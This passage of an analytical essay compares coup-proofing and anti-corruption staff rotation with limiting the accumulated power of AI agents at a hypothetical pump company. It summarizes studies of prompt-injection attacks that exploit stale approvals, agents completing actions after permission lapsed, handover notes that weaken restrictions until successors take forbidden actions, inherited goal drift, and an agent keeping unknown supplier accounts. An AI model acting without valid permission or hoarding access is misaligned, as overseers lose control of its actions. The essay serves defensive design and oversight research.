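Suppose the officers would have a 20 per cent chance of succeeding in a coup now and a 50 per cent chance next year. The ruler can purge until next year's chance falls to 20 per cent (*c* = 1.5). A purge that would cut it to 10 per cent gives the officers reason to strike at once. If their chance is as good now as it will be next year, they won't tolerate a purge of any size. The model therefore predicts that rulers purge when the danger of a coup is temporarily low, rather than when they most need protection.

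Sudduth's data agree with the prediction. Rulers who had taken power in a coup faced an unusually low risk of another for roughly their first three years, probably because the coup had just shown how much support they had. They were also more likely to purge officers in their early years than rulers who had taken power by other means. Within a given country, purges became more likely and reached higher ranks when the estimated coup risk fell below its usual level.

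If rulers generally dismiss people when it is safe to do so, dismissals should look less harmful in the data than they are. That makes it harder to explain the link Baturo and Olar found between dismissals and rulers losing office by saying that weak rulers dismiss more people. But rulers may not time the dismissal of ministers the way they time the dismissal of officers.

The same pattern makes it risky to credit purges with good results. *Military purges and the recurrence of civil conflict* (Braithwaite and Sudduth, 2016) studied dictatorships that had been through a civil war. The relative risk of renewed fighting was 75 per cent lower after a ruler purged top commanders, while purges in general had no significant effect. Braithwaite and Sudduth suggest that removing a general shows rebels that the government is strong. But a ruler who dares to remove a general may already be strong,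 and that strength would deter rebels with or without a purge.

A ruler who dismisses an officer must then decide what to do with him. *To Purge or Not to Purge?* (Goldring and Matthews, 2023), a study of 16 regimes between 1922 and 2020, argues that dictators tend to imprison purged members of a regime's first generation so that neither they nor their allies can retaliate. A ruler who rotates a general instead avoids some of this danger. Rotation also weakens the general, which gives him some reason to strike first, but unlike a dismissed officer he still has a rank and salary to lose.

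There is little direct evidence on rotating commanders. Baturo and Olar's main data cover cabinets and politburos, so they include defence ministers but not the colonels who command tanks near the capital. *Purging Militaries* introduces a dataset of 1,007 purges under 566 rulers, which records the officers' rank, the number removed and whether the ruler used violence. The dataset counts dismissals, demotions and replacements as purges, and has no separate category for generals transferred to an equal command. Sudduth's earlier data have the same limitation. It is plausible that regular transfers keep commanders from winning their troops' loyalty, but these data can't be used to test this.

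### Experiments on bribery

Rotation in civilian offices is easier to study because researchers can simulate it in a laboratory. *Staff Rotation* (Abbink 1999; journal version, *Staff rotation as an anti-corruption policy*, 2004) did this with students in Bonn. Half played firms and half played officials, though the instructions never mentioned bribery. In each of 30 rounds, a firm could offer an official up to 9 experimental talers. Making an offer cost the firm 2 talers, and the official received three times the amount of any bribe accepted. The official then chose between an honest decision, which gave the firm and the official 36 talers each, and a manipulated one. Manipulation gave the firm 56 and the official 30, but cost each of the 16 other players 3. After a bribe of 6 talers and the fee for offering it, manipulation left the firm and the official with 48 each. Each accepted bribe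 also carried a 0.3 per cent chance that both would lose everything they had earned.

An official who has already taken a bribe does better by deciding honestly, unless favouring the firm is likely to bring another bribe. The firm can reward a favour this way only if it meets the same official again. Abbink therefore compared fixed pairs of firms and officials with pairs that changed at random every round.

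| Measure | Fixed pairs | Changing pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Average bribe offered per round | 2.93 talers | 1.65 talers |
| Rounds with a manipulated decision | 43.3 per cent | 14.3 per cent |

Manipulated decisions fell by two-thirds, more than bribes did, because officials who were offered a bribe were also less likely to return the favour. This experiment is better evidence of cause and effect than any comparison of dictators, though the results for fixed pairs came from an earlier experiment that used the same software and almost identical instructions.

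Later experiments confirm that rotation changes what officials do, but its effect on the people who bribe them is less certain. *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle* (Fisar, Krčál and colleagues, 2020) found that rotation reduced the share of bribes that officials accepted and the number of bad decisions, but just as many firms offered bribes. *The efficacy of geographic staff rotation in preventing corruption*, a review of customs services by the anti-corruption centre U4, describes an experiment in which rotation made officials in both Germany and China less corrupt. It also reduced bribe offers, but more among German firms than Chinese ones. The experimenter attributed this difference to Chinese players expecting even a stranger to return a favour.

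In Abbink's experiment, pairs changed every round and participants never learned each other's names. A German government directive of 1998 called for moves every five years in offices prone to corruption, which gives officials plenty of time to form friendships. The experiment also left out the cost of training people for new posts and the loss of what they knew about their old ones.

### Rotation in customs offices

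Evidence from real offices is sparse because people hide bribes and governments tend to introduce rotation after a scandal, when staff are already being careful. U4 reports one success in Moldova, which rotated 168 customs staff in the second half of 2002. After 80 per cent of the staff in the town of Cahul had moved, the office there collected more revenue in a week than in the previous month. The figure came from the customs administration itself, and one good week may only show that the new staff did not yet know the local smugglers.

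Elsewhere, corruption survived rotation because it did not depend on any one official. In Serbia in the 1990s, corrupt networks adapted quickly as officers moved between border crossings. In Shenzhen, several rounds of rotation failed because the division involved copied the bribery practices of others.

Brokers can make rotation counterproductive. U4 describes an economic model in which befriending each new official is too expensive for a client but worthwhile for a broker, who stays in place and can sell the connection to many clients. This makes each corrupt deal cheaper, so corruption can increase. More frequent rotation may solve this by leaving even the broker too little time to recover the cost. The pump company could face a similar problem if one sales representative acted for several foundries and quickly learned how to deal with each new purchasing agent.

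Rotation also gives power to whoever draws up the schedule. In Mexico, a customs official sold a secret rotation schedule to organised criminals, who then knew which officers would be on duty where. Customs officers in Benin paid bribes for lucrative posts and became more corrupt once they arrived, partly to recover the money. Members of the Turkish national police told a researcher that superiors used transfers unfairly, and one admitted obtaining a false medical report to avoid a move he believed was politically motivated. In guidance cited by U4, the World Customs Organisation recommends transfer policies that are transparent and free of favouritism, although a public schedule would also help smugglers.

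### Compulsory leave

Banks use a milder measure, mainly to detect fraud. They require employees in sensitive jobs to take an unbroken period of leave, often two weeks. During that time the employees may not work remotely, and a colleague takes over their duties. This can expose some frauds that need daily attention. For example, a clerk who has taken money from one customer's account may have to cover the gap with a payment from another's, and then cover the new gap. When the clerk is away, the payments stop matching, or a customer calls with a question that the stand-in can't answer.

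The clerk returns to the same desk with the same contacts, so leave does little to reduce accumulated power. It also fails to expose any fraud that can run unattended for a fortnight. But the bank loses the clerk's experience only briefly, which is an advantage over rotation. Rotation can expose problems in the same way if the successor examines what their predecessor left behind. At the pump company, a stand-in who checked the purchasing agent's permissions against the finance director's current instructions would find that the higher deposit limit from the spring was still in force.

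## Rotating AI agents and their credentials

People who run AI agents use "rotation" for three measures. Security staff mean replacing a credential so that the old key stops working. A manager may mean moving an instance to another post, as Mobutu did with his commissioners. An engineer may mean replacing the model, so that the agent in the same post runs on different weights. The table shows how each measure would affect the power that the pump company's purchasing agent has built up.

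| Store of power | Replacing credentials | Moving the instance | Replacing the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | No change | No change if the successor runs on the same model | New weights |
| Current context | No change | The successor starts without it | Gone, unless the company loads it into the new model |
| Memory files | No change | Depends on the handover | No change unless the company clears them |
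| Credentials and permissions | The old credentials stop working | No change, and the moved agent may keep copies | No change |
| Records shared with other agents | No change | No change | No change |
| Money and computing accounts | Closed to anyone who has only the old credential | No change | No change |
| Habits and attachments of people | No change | Suppliers lose the agent they knew | Suppliers lose the style they knew |

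Each of these three measures alone leaves most of the stores unchanged, and none of them affects shared records.

### The life of a credential

A company can limit an agent's power at each stage of a credential's life, beginning with how it issues the credential. The simplest kind is a static key, a fixed string of characters that works for anyone who has it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that a service receiving such a key cannot distinguish the intended agent from a hijacked one. The paper recommends keeping identity separate from authority. An agent can keep the same identity for as long as it works, because proving its identity does not by itself authorize it to do anything. The company's systems authorize an action only after checking the specific request.

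Credentials often permit too much. Permission to send email, for example, does not usually limit the recipients or the purpose. The purchasing agent could instead receive a token (here, a temporary credential) for one payment to one foundry, up to the value of the order.

Expiry does the most to prevent hoarding. Suppose the agent places 20 orders each eight-hour day and receives a token for each order. If the tokens never expire, it has 5,000 after 250 working days. If they expire after an hour, it has two or three at any moment, however long it has been in the role.

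That limit disappears if the agent can renew its own tokens, because it can keep its access indefinitely by renewing them every hour. Renewal has to depend on something outside the agent's control, such as a new order that a person has approved.

Revocation ends a credential early. Surapani and colleagues list reasons to revoke one, including the end of a task, a leak, unusual activity, tampering with the agent's memory, and a change of model or instructions. They also recommend keeping records of retired agents so investigators can later establish who was able to do what.

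### Access that outlasts the credential

An agent needs less than an hour to create access that lasts for years. It could open an account on a foundry's website with a separate password, or let another agent use the company's account. Cancelling the original token would not necessarily undo either.

*ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) analyses what happens when agents pass permissions to one another. Suppose a finance director lets a purchasing agent use the bank account, and the purchasing agent lets an invoice-checking agent use it too. Under cascading revocation, cancelling a permission also cancels any others that depend on it, so if the director cancels the purchasing agent's permission, the invoice-checking agent loses access too. But if the director had also given the invoice-checking agent permission directly, it keeps its access. A list of who can use the account before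 the cancellation would be identical in both cases.

The company therefore needs a record of who granted what to whom. Choi and colleagues prove that many different histories of grants can produce the same list of current access. If ten agents received access in a chain, each from the one before, 45 further grants could be added without changing who has access now. These can be combined in 2⁴⁵ (about 35 trillion) ways, and for any two of the resulting arrangements, some future series of cancellations would have different effects. Allowing each agent only one source for each permission makes the record much smaller, but it removes backup routes that the company might want.

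### Approvals that stay open

The deposit permission from the spring is residual authority that nobody has misused. Three projects in 2026 tested whether agents use such permissions and what stops them.

Four of the eight coding agents in *When Consent Outlives Context* store a user's approval as a rule that also covers later tasks. The paper measures the share of actions normally needing approval that could go ahead without it after a series of ordinary tasks. With Goose, which stores approval for a whole tool at a time, the share was 100 per cent after one task. After 64 tasks it was 84 per cent with Gemini CLI, but 12 per cent with Codex and 11 per cent with OpenCode, which match approvals to more specific commands.

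The researchers then ran 508 simulated attacks, using the broadest kind of rule. Each attack hid malicious instructions in material the agent had to read. With no earlier approvals on file, every attack failed. After 64 ordinary tasks, 35 per cent of attacks succeeded against Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 28 per cent against GPT-4.1. Attacks almost never succeeded against Llama 3.3 or Claude Sonnet 5, which rarely attempted the harmful step.

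Old approvals had little effect on how often the models attempted harm. GPT-4.1 attempted the harmful step in 37 per cent of cases at the start and 41 per cent at the end. But the share of its attempts that went ahead without fresh consent rose from zero to 99.5 per cent.

Restricting each approval to the exact resource cut the attack success rate to under 4 per cent for every model. Restricting it to the current task cut the rate to zero, but users then had to approve the same actions again for each new task. In live tests on Codex, Gemini CLI and Goose, old approvals raised the attack success rate by 25 percentage points on average. Typically, the approved command had stayed the same but something it relied on had changed. An outsider planned the misuse in all these tests, so the tests are evidence that old permissions remain usable, but not that agents hoard them.

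One remedy is to withdraw a permission when its purpose ends. Santos-Grueiro (2026) tested this in *Lingering Authority* with PORTICO, a program that controls a coding agent's access to its tools. An agent repairing one file might receive temporary access to a second, and PORTICO withdraws that access once the tests pass. PORTICO ignores the agent's own claims that somebody has approved an extension. In ten runs, the agent tried to return to a file after its access should have ended. PORTICO refused every time, while an otherwise identical system that didn't withdraw access allowed it every time.

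That contrast follows almost directly from the design, so PORTICO's effect on task completion is more informative. On tasks that often required temporary access, agents running on Qwen3-Coder 30B completed 161 of 185 runs with PORTICO and 180 with a fixed list of permissions. When PORTICO could not grant temporary access, they completed only 21 per cent of runs.

Permission can also end while an agent is working on a task. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) tested five models that were told to make a change only while the approval, and the conditions behind it, still held. The approval or one of the conditions then changed before the agent had finished. The table shows how often each model completed the task without valid permission.

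| Model | Not told of the change | Told of the change | Able to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

(Claude Fable 5 has smaller totals because its provider's safety filter refused some of the requests.)

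The column for agents that could check is more informative, because an agent that cannot know about a withdrawal can hardly be disobeying it. GPT-5.6 Sol checked after the change in 34 of 36 runs. Claude Sonnet 5.5 stopped every time someone told it about the withdrawal, but checked in only 12 runs.

In Santos-Grueiro's remedy, the service that carries out an action checks the agent's permission at the moment of acting, so the safeguard does not depend on the agent's diligence. In a set of programming tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol and the two Claude models published all 12 pieces of work with lapsed approval when the service did not check, and none when it did. When the service refused, they usually published to a test site for which they had separate permission, as their instructions directed. The check cannot reverse an action completed before the permission ended, such as a payment made a second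 earlier.

### What a handover file passes on

Moving an AI instance out of purchasing achieves little if its successor inherits everything, but the successor does need to know what has already been done. *Do Not Restart* (2026) describes an agent that has to pay an invoice and send the receipt, and hands over the task after paying. A successor that knew only the original request might pay the invoice again.

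Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, measured how much knowledge survives a handover, using 56 small computer games with hidden rules. Either a single agent played a game eight times and remembered everything, or eight agents played it once each, and each left its successor a note of at most 300 characters. All six models learned less from the notes, losing between 19 and 48 per cent of what the single agent had gained from its memory. With three of the models, Liu also gave new agents the complete record of earlier plays, and these agents did about as well as the single agent.

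A company that passes on the full record therefore replaces the instance without removing what the old one knew. A short note removes more, but it may remove the wrong things. With the two strongest models, 87 to 89 per cent of the facts that one note stated correctly were also correct in the next note. Most of what disappeared was evidence that no single player had yet made sense of. At the pump company, a short note might preserve the name of the salesman who does favours and lose the scattered signs that a foundry is heading for bankruptcy. Liu's games are much simpler than purchasing, so the percentages may not carry over.

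Handover notes can also weaken restrictions. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated office tasks in which an agent had to wait for approval before acting. One agent noticed that the approval was missing, and a second agent then worked from a handover note. When the note had been summarised several times, the restriction lost its force in 97 per cent of cases. When the note left the problem for somebody else to settle, the restriction lost its force in 77 per cent of cases, and the second agent took the forbidden action in 61 per cent. Sun and colleagues chose these notes to expose the problem, so ordinary handovers may weaken restrictions less often.

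They fixed this by restoring the whole restriction: the instruction to stop, what is missing, who can supply it, and what to do in the meantime. With one set of notes, this reduced the rate of the forbidden action from 85 per cent to zero. Without such care, rotation could give the purchasing agent's successor more freedom than its predecessor had, because the handover would preserve the permission to pay higher deposits but omit the condition attached to it.

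A company can also separate facts from advice in the handover note. The sample note in *Handoff Debt* (2026), which concerns coding agents, has two parts. Software fills in one with facts such as the files changed and the latest test result. In the other, the departing agent explains the problem as it understands it and recommends a next step. The pump company could take open orders and unpaid invoices straight from its books, and have a person check the departing agent's advice for favouritism towards particular suppliers.

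### A successor with the same weights

A new commissioner in Mobutu's Zaire had his own friends and ambitions, and little reason to protect his predecessor's arrangements. But instances of the same AI model tend to behave alike, so if one tends to keep spare accounts open in case they prove useful, its replacement will tend to do so too.

Outsiders can take advantage of this. Rotation worked in Abbink's bribery experiment because a firm could not count on meeting the same official again. But a sales representative who finds an argument that persuades an AI purchasing agent to pay a large deposit can try it again on every new instance. If the handover file also records past favours, the representative is in effect still dealing with the same agent.

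The objection is weaker when an agent's power came from convenience. Stored passwords, the effects of months of persuasion by one supplier and a misunderstanding about deposit limits are all part of an instance's persistent state, so a fresh instance without that state lacks them even if its weights are identical.

### A successor that is a different model

Replacing the model avoids the problem of identical weights, but the new model may continue the old one's behaviour. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini manage a simulated share portfolio with instructions to maximise profit. Under pressure to favour companies with low emissions, it drifted from that goal. Newer models that started afresh almost completely resisted the same pressure. But when they took over GPT-4o-mini's record after 30 steps, some continued its drift, and others identified the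 correct goal but did not fully return to it.

Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the experiments. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and the newer ones received the old record in their own conversation, which probably influences a model more than a handover file does. Even so, a company that replaces a model because it distrusts its behaviour should be wary of passing its record on to the new one.

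A change of model also raises the question of whether old permissions should still apply. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, propose that each permission should specify which changes it can survive, and should have a ceiling that no record of good performance can raise. If *B* is everything the director has agreed to allow under the permission, and *P* is what the system proposes to allow at the moment, the agent may do only what is in both:

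allowed actions = *P* ∩ *B*

Suppose the payment ceiling is €20,000 per order. A new model might start with a limit of €2,000 and earn a higher one, but going above €20,000 would require a new decision by the director. If the permission does not cover a change of model, the system suspends the permission when the model changes, even if the new model needs no extra authority. Zhang and Zhang prove that agents cannot exceed the ceiling as long as a monitor that the agents can't alter checks every action and correctly identifies its effects. They have not measured how well the scheme works in practice.

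Evidence about an old model may not apply to its replacement. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a test on version 17 of an agent's software. The result is still genuine after an upgrade to version 18, but it may not describe the upgraded system. A company that replaces a model to escape its dispositions gets a model whose dispositions it knows less about.

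### A quarterly rotation at the pump company

At the end of March, the pump company moves its purchasing instance to travel bookings and starts a new one in purchasing. Suppose the old instance has opened twelve supplier accounts, and the company knows about only nine of them.

If the company copies the notes across, the problem gets worse. The old instance still has the passwords, so both it and its successor can now use all twelve accounts. The higher deposit limit from the shortage also remains in force.

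A more careful rotation would take several steps:

1. The finance director cancels the old instance's payment credential and lets every special permission lapse, then renews only those that purchasing still needs.
2. The company asks its suppliers which accounts exist in its name, and changes the passwords. Suppose this uncovers two of the three missing accounts.
3. Separate software stores the new passwords and logs in when the successor has an approved order, so the successor never has the passwords itself.
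4. The company builds the handover file from its order book and copies any restrictions in the director's original words.
5. A person checks the old instance's notes, passes on useful facts such as which foundry runs late in August, and removes the purchasing notes before the instance starts on travel.
6. Suppliers begin writing to a general purchasing address.

One account is still missing from the company's list. The old instance can use it only if it saved the password somewhere the company did not look, so it keeps independent power through at most one account in twelve. This limit depends heavily on the suppliers' answers, because the company can't change the password for an account it doesn't know about.

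A quarter is also much longer than the life of an hourly token. An instance could open a dozen accounts in its first week and use them for the remaining twelve weeks. By June, its successor may have opened much the same accounts, since it runs on the same model and deals with the same foundries. In that case, the cause would probably be the model or the job, and replacing the instance again would be unlikely to prevent more such accounts.

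## Counterbalancing armed forces: what the evidence shows

Counterbalancing leaves the army as it is and relies on another armed force to stop a coup, whereas rotation and credential checks weaken whoever holds a post. The other force may be a presidential guard, a militarised police force or a militia. It needs its own command and access to the places that plotters would try to seize, as the political scientist Erica De Bruin explains in Hamilton College's interview *De Bruin Book Addresses Hot Topic* (2020).

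### Two ways to stop a coup

Powell, in *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état* (2012), expected counterbalancing to make plots harder to organise because commanders of rival forces seldom meet. In a country with a single army, a colonel who wants to overthrow the president can sound out other commanders at routine meetings without arousing suspicion. Where there are rival forces, he may have to move first and appeal over the radio to units that have not agreed to take part.

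A counterweight such as a presidential guard can also fight once a coup has begun. The guard has its own budget, recruits and standing, all of which it could lose under new rulers. The plotters might promise to leave it alone, but they would have good reason to break that promise, because the deposed president could call on the guard to restore him. The guard's officers can foresee this, so they may be better off resisting. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*, a review of De Bruin's book, describes this as a commitment problem.

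If coordination is the main obstacle to a coup, many plots should collapse before anyone hears of them, and coup attempts should be rarer where rulers counterbalance. If resistance from other forces is the main obstacle, attempts should fail more often. They might also become rarer, since officers who expect a fight have less reason to try.

### Attempts fail more often

De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d'état*, found that coup attempts against rulers who counterbalanced were less likely to succeed, but no less frequent. Of the sixteen attempts she examined in detail, twelve failed. Resistance by other forces mattered much more in these cases than coordination problems.

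Her book, *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020), reaches the same conclusion. De Bruin compiled data on 110 countries over fifty years from more than 2,200 sources, including government documents and the memoirs of coup participants. For each force, she recorded who supervised it, how the regime staffed and equipped it, and where it was stationed. *6+1 Questions* (De Bruin 2021) notes that her data, unlike those of many earlier studies, include rulers who fell as well as rulers who survived.

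Jin (2024), in *Coup-proofing: latent concept and measurement*, credits the defeat of a 2019 coup attempt in Gabon largely to forces outside the army that normally took orders from the interior minister, including the national gendarmerie.

De Bruin found that an army's strength had little to do with either counterbalancing or the success of coups. This is evidence against the idea that coups failed under counterbalancing rulers because those rulers had weaker armies.

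A lower success rate doesn't necessarily make a ruler safer. Suppose ten attempts would normally lead to five successful coups. If a new militia provokes five more hurried attempts, which all fail, the success rate drops from a half to a third, but just as many rulers fall. This is unlikely to fully explain the lower success rate, because De Bruin's case studies include attempts that failed when other forces fought back.

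### A new force can provoke the army

De Bruin found that a coup attempt is more likely in the year after a ruler creates a new security force. One of her examples is Ghana, where President Kwame Nkrumah had been enlarging a regiment called the President's Own Guard and wanted to set up a people's militia. He said the militia would support Rhodesian independence, but army officers believed he meant to replace them, and they resented the money and recruits going to other forces.

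The plotters overthrew Nkrumah in February 1966, while he was on a trip to Vietnam and the army's top commanders were at a meeting in Addis Ababa. Colonel Emmanuel Kotoka moved troops from Kumasi towards the capital, and the plotters quickly took the presidential palace, the defence ministry, the radio station and the post office. The police commissioner, John Harlley, then complained in a speech that Nkrumah had spent over half a million pounds a year on a "private army" while neglecting the national one. Harlley had every reason to exaggerate after the coup, but his complaint fits what Nkrumah was doing.

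De Bruin compared Nkrumah with Siaka Stevens in Sierra Leone and Fidel Castro in Cuba, who both set up paramilitary police without provoking a coup. In her wider data, new popular militias and new intelligence services raised the risk of a coup attempt in the following year, while new presidential guards and militarised police had no statistically significant effect. That is weak evidence that guards and police are safe to create, because once the data are divided by type of force, there may be too few new guards to reveal a moderate effect.

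A ruler's yearly chance of losing power to a coup is the chance of an attempt multiplied by the chance that it succeeds. Since 1950, countries have had a coup attempt in about 8 per cent of years, and around 45 per cent of those attempts have succeeded, which gives a yearly risk of about 3.6 per cent. If a counterweight cut the chance of success to 30 per cent, attempts could rise to 12 per cent of years before the ruler was worse off. A temporary rise in attempts might be worth accepting if the counterweight keeps working afterwards.

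Coup attempts rarely lead to civil war, but De Bruin found that an armed counterweight makes this more likely. Her example is the Dominican Republic, where a coup in 1963 was bloodless but another in 1965 grew into a civil war. If counterweights defeat coups by giving some soldiers a reason to fight, some coups will turn into battles that neither side wins quickly.

### Do rulers counterbalance because they are in danger?

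De Bruin thinks that creating new forces provokes coup attempts, but she acknowledges that her data cannot rule out another explanation. A ruler may set up a new guard after hearing rumours of a plot, and the plotters may strike anyway, in which case the guard would precede the attempt without having caused it.

Kyzym (2025), in *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups*, studied when dictators counterbalance, given that the army might retaliate. He argues that they do so more after a failed coup. He tested this using difference-in-differences, comparing changes over time in regimes that had a failed coup with changes in regimes that did not. This method removes fixed differences between the two groups, but it is valid only if both would have changed in the same way without a failed coup. The effect was statistically significant but moderate. Kyzym also describes Sierra Leone and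 Turkey, where President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan purged the armed forces after the failed coup of 2016.

Sudduth found similar timing for purges, which rulers tend to carry out when the danger of a coup is temporarily low. A failed coup exposes some plotters and gives the ruler an excuse to act against others, so the army may be unable to object to a new guard force.

Kyzym's finding could mean that De Bruin's estimates overstate or understate how much new forces provoke coups, depending on how a failed coup affects the risk of another. If one failed coup tends to lead to a second, rulers who respond by adding forces will seem to have provoked the second attempt. But if a failed coup weakens the army for a while, rulers are adding forces when an attempt is unlikely, and the provocation may be greater than De Bruin estimates. Comparing rulers who did and did not add a force after similar failed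 coups would help to settle this.

### How many forces, and how evenly matched

Counterweights differ greatly in size. A few hundred palace guards can hardly have the same effect as a second army. A common way to allow for this is to calculate the effective number of forces from each one's share, *s*, of the total strength:

effective number = 1 / (*s₁*² + *s₂*² + …)

The effective number of forces is 2 for two equal forces and 3 for three equal forces. If the army has 90 per cent of the strength and a guard has 10 per cent, it is only about 1.2.

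In *The Impact of Institutional Coup-Proofing on Coup Attempts and Coup Outcomes*, Böhmelt and Pilster (2015) expected that dividing the armed forces would lower the risk of a coup until a country had about two equally strong military organisations, and that further division would raise it. Their data for 1975 to 1999 supported this for coup attempts, but not for whether the attempts succeeded.

De Bruin found nearly the reverse. In her data, counterbalancing affects whether coups succeed but does not make attempts rarer. According to Jin's summary, Powell found that the effective number of ground forces had no significant relationship with coup attempts or their success, but that countries with paramilitary forces had fewer attempts and a lower success rate.

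| Study | What it examines | Coup attempts | Chance that an attempt succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Bruin | Security forces outside the army's command | No fewer, and more in the year after a new force | Lower |
| Böhmelt and Pilster | Division of the military into rival organisations | Least likely with about two equal forces | No clear pattern |
| Powell | Effective number of ground forces | No significant relationship | No significant relationship |
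| Powell | Presence of paramilitary forces | Fewer | Lower |

Some of the disagreement may arise because risk falls and then rises as counterbalancing increases. A linear test can miss that relationship because the fall and the rise cancel out. This could reconcile Powell's result for the number of forces with Böhmelt and Pilster's result for attempts, but it would not explain why the success of attempts follows a pattern in De Bruin's data and not in Böhmelt and Pilster's.

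The studies also count different things. A small gendarmerie with a post beside the radio station could defeat a coup but would barely change the effective number of forces. Two large armies on opposite borders would change that number a lot and might do nothing to protect the palace. De Bruin's approach is better suited to testing whether a counterweight can stop a coup, because it accounts for who commands a force and where it is stationed.

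Gutmann, who reviewed De Bruin's book for the *Journal of Peace Research*, praised the data but wanted to see how the results for coup success changed with other measures of counterbalancing. His own research had left him "unimpressed" with counterbalancing's ability to prevent coups. He considers this consistent with De Bruin's findings, and it is, if preventing a coup means stopping officers from attempting one.

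*The Myth of Coup-proofing*, a study of the Middle East and North Africa between 1950 and 2013, concludes that sophisticated coup-proofing ended runs of repeated coups and kept rulers in office longer. However long they stayed, their general risk of a coup remained high.

### A model of gains, strength and information

The studies above mostly look for patterns in when coups happen and succeed. *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (Baker, Eltokhy and Guo, 2026) starts from a model of how people decide whether to join a coup. The model separates how much they would gain, how strong the regime is, and how accurately they can judge its strength.

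In the model, a coup attempt occurs whenever the average gain from a successful coup, *b*, exceeds zero. Each potential participant gets an imprecise impression of the regime's strength and decides whether to join. If the regime has a strength of 0.4, the coup succeeds when at least 40 per cent join. Those who join receive *b* if the coup succeeds and lose 1 if it fails.

When everyone's impression is almost exact, there is a simple formula for the strongest regime that a coup can overthrow. Call that strength *t*. A person who is undecided about joining can't tell whether most others are slightly more or slightly less confident, so any turnout from nobody to everybody seems equally likely. The chance that turnout reaches *t* is then 1 − *t*. The person is undecided because the expected gain equals the expected loss:

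(1 − *t*) × *b* = *t* × 1, so *t* = *b*/(1 + *b*)

If officers gain 1 from overthrowing the ruler, a coup can overthrow any regime with a strength of up to 0.5. A new guard that raises a regime's strength from 0.4 to 0.6 would therefore make the coup fail. But if officers resent the guard so much that their gain rises to 3, a coup can overthrow any regime with a strength of up to 0.75, and the ruler falls despite the guard. Nkrumah's fall could be read this way, although his militia did not yet exist.

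Baker and colleagues fitted a fuller version of the model, which allows for less exact impressions, to data on coups since 1950. Their main estimates cover 5,076 country-years, 398 of which had a coup attempt. They then simulated the effect of increasing every regime's coup-proofing by one standard deviation. In the simulation, successful coups rose by 15.5 per cent, from 173 to about 200, and failed ones fell by 11.9 per cent, from 225 to about 198.

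Baker and colleagues suggest that this result may reflect rulers' weakness, because rulers in danger have more reason to adopt coup-proofing. Their model cannot separate this explanation from the literal reading, that coup-proofing itself helps plotters. Their measure also covers coup-proofing in general, so the result does not directly contradict De Bruin's finding that counterweights make coups fail.

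The number of attempts stayed at 398 in the simulation because Baker and colleagues assumed that coup-proofing affects only the regime's strength. Nkrumah's case suggests that it can also change what officers stand to gain. When Baker and colleagues dropped the assumption in a simpler version of the model, they found almost no relationship between coup-proofing and attempts. This agrees with De Bruin's finding that counterbalancing does not deter officers from attempting coups, though a deterrent effect and a provocative one could also be cancelling each other out.

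### Sudan's second army

Sudan had a long history of coups when President Omar al-Bashir, who had taken power in one in 1989, began to build up a second force. *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts*, a working paper, records 17 coup attempts in Sudan, six of which succeeded. Only Bolivia and Argentina had more attempts.

In 2013 Bashir's government formed the Rapid Support Forces out of militias that had fought for it in Darfur. At first they mainly fought rebels, but they also protected Bashir from his army. They answered to the intelligence service and later to Bashir himself. Their commander, Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, often called Hemedti, acquired his own income from gold mining. The force was well armed and had its own command and interests.

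Counterbalancing did not save Bashir. In April 2019, after months of protests, the army's generals removed him, and Hemedti, who commanded the Rapid Support Forces, sided with them. He became deputy head of the council that took over. In October 2021 the army and the Rapid Support Forces together removed the civilians they had been sharing power with. They then quarrelled over a plan to merge the Rapid Support Forces into the army, including how quickly to do it, and went to war with each other in April 2023.

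The commitment problem that De Bruin describes helps to explain both events. A guard resists a coup because it expects the new rulers to disband it. But Hemedti's force was so strong that the generals could not easily disband it, so their offer of a share in power was believable, and he no longer needed Bashir to keep his force. The merger plan later threatened him with losing that force, the same threat that leads a guard to resist a coup, and by then he had the troops to fight.

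Sudan also shows a problem with the idea that two evenly matched forces are safest. Böhmelt and Pilster's results are about how often coups begin. An even balance may well discourage officers from starting one, but if fighting breaks out, neither side can expect to win quickly. Sudan cannot show how often counterweights turn on the rulers who created them, because it is a single case and the Rapid Support Forces had purposes besides protecting Bashir.

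### When a counterweight works

A counterweight needs a separate command because plotters in the army could otherwise order it to stand aside. Putting the force under a different ministry isn't enough. The interior minister normally commanded the gendarmes who helped defeat the coup attempt in Gabon, but Jin warns that a minister from the military might help the plotters. For this reason, rulers often give the interior and defence ministries to civilian relatives or loyalists.

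The force's interests must also differ from the army's, and its members must expect to lose something if the ruler falls. In many countries the first condition leads to the second, since a force that competes with the army for money and recruits has reason to fear a government run by the army. In Sudan only the first condition held, because Hemedti competed with the generals but no longer needed Bashir. A ruler can reduce this risk by keeping the force dependent on him for its pay and weapons, but that may leave it too weak to stop the army. This is the same guardianship dilemma that rulers face with their generals.

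Finally, a counterweight has to be able to act in time, but it need not defeat the whole army. In *If You'll Be My Bodyguard*, Matthews (2025) found that coups between 1950 and 2017 were more likely to succeed when the plotters captured the leader. His findings also suggest that capture is less likely if the regime already has a presidential guard. A guard that gets the president out of the palace may give other units time to decide that the coup is failing.

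The same position makes a disloyal guard especially dangerous, because soldiers who can defend a palace can also seize it. In August 2023, a month after Tchiani's coup in Niger, the head of Gabon's Republican Guard overthrew his own president. Software can be given narrower powers. For example, the pump company could let one instance block payments without letting it make any.

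## Fragmenting work among AI instances

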